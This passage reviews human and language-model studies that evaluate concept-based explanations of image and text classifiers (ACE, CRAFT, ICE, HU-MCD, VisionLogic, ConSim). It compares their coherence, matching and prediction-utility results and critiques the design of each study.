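Most concept methods group patches with similar embeddings, and these patches tend to look alike. The row of patches shown for a concept therefore tends to look coherent whether or not the final layer gives the concept's direction any weight. In the ACE paper, Ghorbani and colleagues note that asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van. Its patches should therefore form a tidy cluster that anyone could name. Yet they found asphalt unimportant for the prediction, while the "Police" lettering mattered. Suppose asphalt scores 4 in a photograph and has a weight of 0.1, while lettering scores 1 and has a weight of 5. Asphalt then adds 0.4 to the logit and lettering adds 5, even though both rows of patches look equally convincing.

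Even a network that has learned nothing can yield concepts whose image crops look alike. Fel and colleagues ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights as a sanity check, and the concepts it found mostly grouped crops by colour. Most people could probably spot a red crop in a row of green ones, so these concepts might well pass a test of coherence.

People may also rate an important concept as incoherent because the network relies on a pattern that they don't perceive as one thing. Grobrügge and colleagues mention this difference between human and machine similarity as a possible source of incoherent concepts in HU-MCD.

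### Finding the odd one out and choosing a name

Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people sets of six images and asked which one didn't belong. Participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts, compared with 17% for guessing. ACE has an advantage in this test because it discards segments that fit a cluster badly before anyone sees them.

In another task, 30 participants saw four segments of an ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These two groups had seen the same segments but would expect different things from the network if a photograph showed someone from behind.

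Fel and colleagues ran a similar odd-one-out test for CRAFT with 73 volunteers, about half of whom worked in machine learning. Participants saw five crops, one of which came from a different concept of the same class, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Those who worked in machine learning found the odd one out 70% of the time, and the others 61%. With sub-concepts these figures rose to 75% and 67%, though only the increase for those outside machine learning was statistically significant.

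For ICE, Zhang and colleagues designed a harder task. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to decide which of five concepts from the same class it showed. They practiced on five images, which they could look back at during the 15 test images. They also described each concept in one or two words and filled in a questionnaire about how satisfying the explanations were. Zhang and colleagues concluded from this study that NMF is more interpretable than PCA and K-means.

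Grobrügge and colleagues adapted this task to compare HU-MCD with ACE and MCD. Their 41 participants each saw 15 examples, covering all three methods and five ImageNet classes. They could choose up to three candidates, or none.

| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61% | 38% | 38% |

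MCD's concepts were somewhat recognisable but hard to tell apart, because several concepts of the same class often looked very similar. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the score expected from guessing, so the matching scores may be slightly too high for all three methods.

ACE did far worse here than in its own test, where participants were almost always right. The tasks differ, though, and telling a wheel from four other parts of the same van is harder than spotting an image that doesn't belong. A coherence score therefore means little without a description of the wrong answers participants could choose.

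The ICE and HU-MCD studies both describe their matching task as "task prediction", and Grobrügge and colleagues report the result as prediction accuracy. Participants predicted which concept a region belonged to, but they never had to predict the network's output.

### Guessing the model's answer

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) designed a way to test whether any kind of explanation helps people predict the model.

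1. A participant studies some images together with the model's answers and an explanation of each answer. The true labels are left out, since the aim is to learn about the model.
2. The participant then guesses the model's answers for new images, without any explanations.
3. Another group does the same but never sees an explanation.

The utility of the explanation is

utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

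If people are right 60% of the time without explanations and 75% with them, utility is 75/60 = 1.25. The explanation has to be hidden in the second step because it can give away the answer. For example, a row of concepts headed "wolf" would let anyone guess "wolf" without understanding why the model chose it.

Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of heatmap with 1,150 people in three scenarios. In one, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to discover this bias. In another, the model sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to classify. The third used pairs of similar ImageNet classes, and the model had misclassified half of the images.

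Fel and colleagues repeated the test with CRAFT and ACE, using between 22 and 32 people per group. For the last scenario they used kit foxes and red foxes. CRAFT had a utility of 1.53 for huskies and wolves, 1.15 for leaves and 0.87 for foxes, so it helped in two of the three scenarios. ACE scored 1.15, 1.05 and 0.78. ACE's concepts had been almost perfectly coherent in its own odd-one-out test, while participants in CRAFT's test missed the intruder about a third of the time. The studies used different networks and images, but better coherence didn't guarantee better predictions.

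Participants in the husky task improved impressively, from about 62% correct to 94%, but they only had to learn that the background mattered. A heatmap can show that, and one of the heatmap methods Colin and colleagues tested scored 1.34. CRAFT scored 1.38 when participants saw its rows of crops without the maps of where each concept appears. An explanation could also do well on this task with badly wrong importances, as long as it ranked snow first.

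For the foxes, participants predicted the model's answers with 52% accuracy using CRAFT and 47% using ACE, about what they would get by guessing. If the model misclassified half of the test images, a participant who always named the right species would match the model's answer on only half of them. Concepts such as ears and fur may have helped people recognise the fox, but that doesn't help them predict the model's mistakes.

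### The same test with a different result

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared their method, *VisionLogic*, with ACE and CRAFT. VisionLogic uses single entries of the embedding as concepts. It selects entries by adding up their contributions to the logits, largest first, until the predicted class is ahead. For each selected entry, it then looks for an image region that switches the entry off when blurred, and shows that region in a box.

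Of 531 recruits, 465 passed the screening. Geng and colleagues divided them among three scenarios and five conditions, in groups of 18 to 45 people. Participants studied 5, 10 and then 15 images, with seven test images after each round. The leaf photographs were no longer available, so Geng and colleagues used otters and beavers to test whether explanations reveal a strategy that isn't obvious. The control group saw a heatmap instead of concepts.

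| Scenario | Study | Accuracy without explanation | Control | ACE | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | CRAFT's | 62% | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.53 | – |
| Husky or wolf | VisionLogic's | 68% | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| Leaves | CRAFT's | 75% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.15 | – |
| Otter or beaver | VisionLogic's | 89% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | CRAFT's | 60% | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 | – |
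| Kit fox or red fox | VisionLogic's | 86% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

For huskies and wolves, VisionLogic was significantly better than every other condition. For otters and beavers, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not than no explanation (p = 0.16). That group had only 18 people, and there was little room for improvement because, with 89% correct at the start, a perfect participant would reach a utility of only 1.12. For the foxes, no differences were significant.

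CRAFT's utility for huskies and wolves fell from 1.53 in Fel and colleagues' study to 0.89 in Geng and colleagues' study. Part of the gap comes from the formula, because participants in the later study started at 68% correct, which limits utility to 1.47. But accuracy with CRAFT also fell, from 94% to 61%, and the formula can't explain that. A likely cause is the way the explanations were displayed. Geng and colleagues showed all three methods' concepts as boxes on the image, so that differences in presentation wouldn't affect the result. CRAFT normally shows rows of crops, and most of its benefit in Fel and colleagues' study came from those rows. If the boxes replaced the rows, participants saw the same concepts but lost much of what had made them useful. The images, the participants and possibly the network also differed between the studies.

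VisionLogic's boxes are less specific than the blurring test suggests. On 100 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, VisionLogic's search found a region that switched the entry off in 90% of cases. A search that placed boxes of about the same size at random succeeded in 81%. VisionLogic's accepted regions typically covered 46% of the image, and the random ones covered 61%. A box that covers nearly half a photograph may be enough to show that a model responds to snow, but it doesn't identify much else.

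### What the comparison groups saw

No group in either prediction study saw random or wrong concepts. ACE's choice between a concept and random segments tested meaningfulness rather than prediction, and the wrong answers in ICE's and HU-MCD's matching tasks were other real concepts of the same class. Fel and colleagues had unsuitable concepts from the network with random weights but didn't show them to participants.

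In their prediction test, Colin and colleagues used a control map that highlights whatever stands out in an image, regardless of the model. They used it to check whether people do better just because they have something extra to look at, and mostly people didn't. Geng and colleagues describe their control as the same kind of map, but the paper they cite for it introduced a heatmap based on the model's own gradients, so their control may have given people information about the model.

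A heatmap is also a poor control for rows of crops. CRAFT takes its crops from images that the model assigned to a class, so each row gives participants extra examples of the model's behaviour. If the images classified as "wolf" are full of snow, even random crops from them will show snow. Showing one group random crops from the same images would measure how much of CRAFT's benefit comes from sorting the crops into concepts. Another group could see CRAFT's concepts for a different network that relies on the animals. If that group predicted the original model just as well, the benefit would not come from the concepts matching the model.

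In the CRAFT study, Fel and colleagues also seem to have compared new participants with an earlier group instead of assigning people to conditions at random. The accuracies for participants who saw no explanation are identical, to the decimal, to those Colin and colleagues had already published. A difference between the two groups could account for a few percentage points, but hardly for the rise in accuracy from 62% to 94%.

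Colin and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial images in which the researchers knew which features biased the classifier. People identified those features no better with concept explanations or altered versions of the images than with no explanation.

### Language models in place of people

An explanation's simulatability is how well it enables someone to predict, or simulate, a model's answers. *ConSim* (2025) measures this by having large language models use explanations to make the predictions. It tests text classifiers, not image classifiers, on short biographies, tweets and two sets of film reviews. The classifiers' tasks include identifying a person's occupation and the emotion in a tweet.

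The language model gets a description of the task and the most important concepts for each class, with each concept shown as a few words that activate it strongly. In some cases, the prompt also includes example texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output. The language model then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without an explanation. Simulatability is the share of predictions that match the classifier's outputs. The main experiment covered 24,560 combinations of texts, classifiers and methods, and cost about seven dollars.

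With GPT-4o-mini as the user, NMF ranked first. SAEs and independent component analysis, another way to factorise the embeddings, tied for second. PCA and SVD ranked below no explanation at all. With ties counted as half a win, NMF beat no explanation in 65% of comparisons and SVD in 44%. But SVD reconstructs embeddings well and, unsurprisingly, scored higher than NMF on several automatic measures. *ConSim* suggests that SVD packs too much information into each direction, while NMF and SAEs are easier to use because their scores are never negative and are often zero.

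Using the embedding's own entries as concepts, without factorisation, came fourth, and NMF beat this approach in only 53% of comparisons. For these classifiers, explanations evidently provided most of their benefit without a concept method.

The explanations helped only when the classes had anonymous names, such as "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". With real names, GPT-4o-mini seems to have classified the texts itself without using the concepts. People can do the same with images if they already know what an otter looks like, which may be why participants in VisionLogic's study got 89% right without an explanation.

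Two versions of Gemini 1.5 also ranked NMF first and PCA and SVD in the bottom three. But agreement among language models doesn't show that people would agree with them, as *ConSim* acknowledges. Current models are much stronger, so they may use an explanation better or benefit less from it. With image concepts, the user would also have to work out what a row of patches has in common. *ConSim* avoids this step by showing words.

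### How many concepts a person can use

Ramaswamy tested 125 people on explanations made of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts. The concepts came from human labels, so people didn't have to work out what they were. Participants marked which concepts were present in each of ten photographs, and the explanation then gave a score for each of four scene types.

| Concepts | Present concepts recognised | Typical time per image | Model's answer predicted |
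|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 | 61.0% | 28 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46 seconds | 63.6% |

Another group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts. They predicted the model's answer 60.0% of the time and took only 12 seconds per image, so the concepts offered little advantage.

The prediction accuracies in the table come from applying the explanation's formula to the concepts participants marked. The study included only photographs for which the formula gives the model's answer if every concept is marked correctly, so someone with perfect recognition would have scored 100%. The whole drop to about 64% comes from people misjudging which concepts were present. A SURF error of zero wouldn't prevent this, because SURF uses the concept scores that the method computes, while someone predicting the model's answer for a new image has to estimate them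 by eye. Unnamed concepts are probably even harder to judge, since participants in HU-MCD's study matched even the best method's concepts correctly only 70% of the time.

The upper limit of 32 concepts is based partly on preference. When asked to trade simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and no participant had to mark 64, so the study doesn't establish a number of concepts beyond which explanations stop working.

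More recent results suggest that the limit applies to how many concepts a reader sees, not how many a method finds. *ConSim* tried between 3 and 500 concepts, and the best number was often very high, but it showed the language model only those above an importance threshold. VisionLogic typically needed one to seven entries per image to reproduce the predicted class, depending on the network. Neither study varied how many concepts people saw, so Ramaswamy's study remains the direct evidence on human limits.

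### Human judgments and output error on the same concepts

Among these human studies, only the ICE study also measured output error. PCA's reconstructions matched the classifier best, with NMF close behind and K-means last, and the gap between PCA and NMF widened with more concepts. NMF did best in the tests with people, even though PCA had the smallest output error, but three factorisations are too few to show a general pattern. Participants only matched, named and rated the concepts, so the study doesn't show whether a smaller output error helps people predict the classifier.

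In Grobrügge and colleagues' human study, people matched ACE's concepts more accurately than MCD's, but MCD did better on their insertion test. MCD also overtook HU-MCD in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark once both had many concepts, although people found MCD's concepts the hardest to tell apart.

Colin and colleagues found that none of the faithfulness measures they tested predicted how much a heatmap method helped people predict the model. Measures of how complex a heatmap looked were better at predicting when it would fail to help. These results may not carry over to concepts, which are meant to supply what heatmaps leave out.

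*ConSim* made the corresponding comparison for concepts, though with text and language models. Simulatability had a rank correlation of 0.42 with how well the reconstruction preserved the classifier's logits, 0.46 with how well it preserved the probabilities, and only 0.28 with completeness. The strongest correlation, −0.62, was with the share of concepts active at once, so explanations with fewer active concepts tended to be more useful. None of these studies ran that comparison with people and image concepts. Doing so would mean giving different groups explanations of the same network with known output errors, and measuring how well each group predicts the network's answers.
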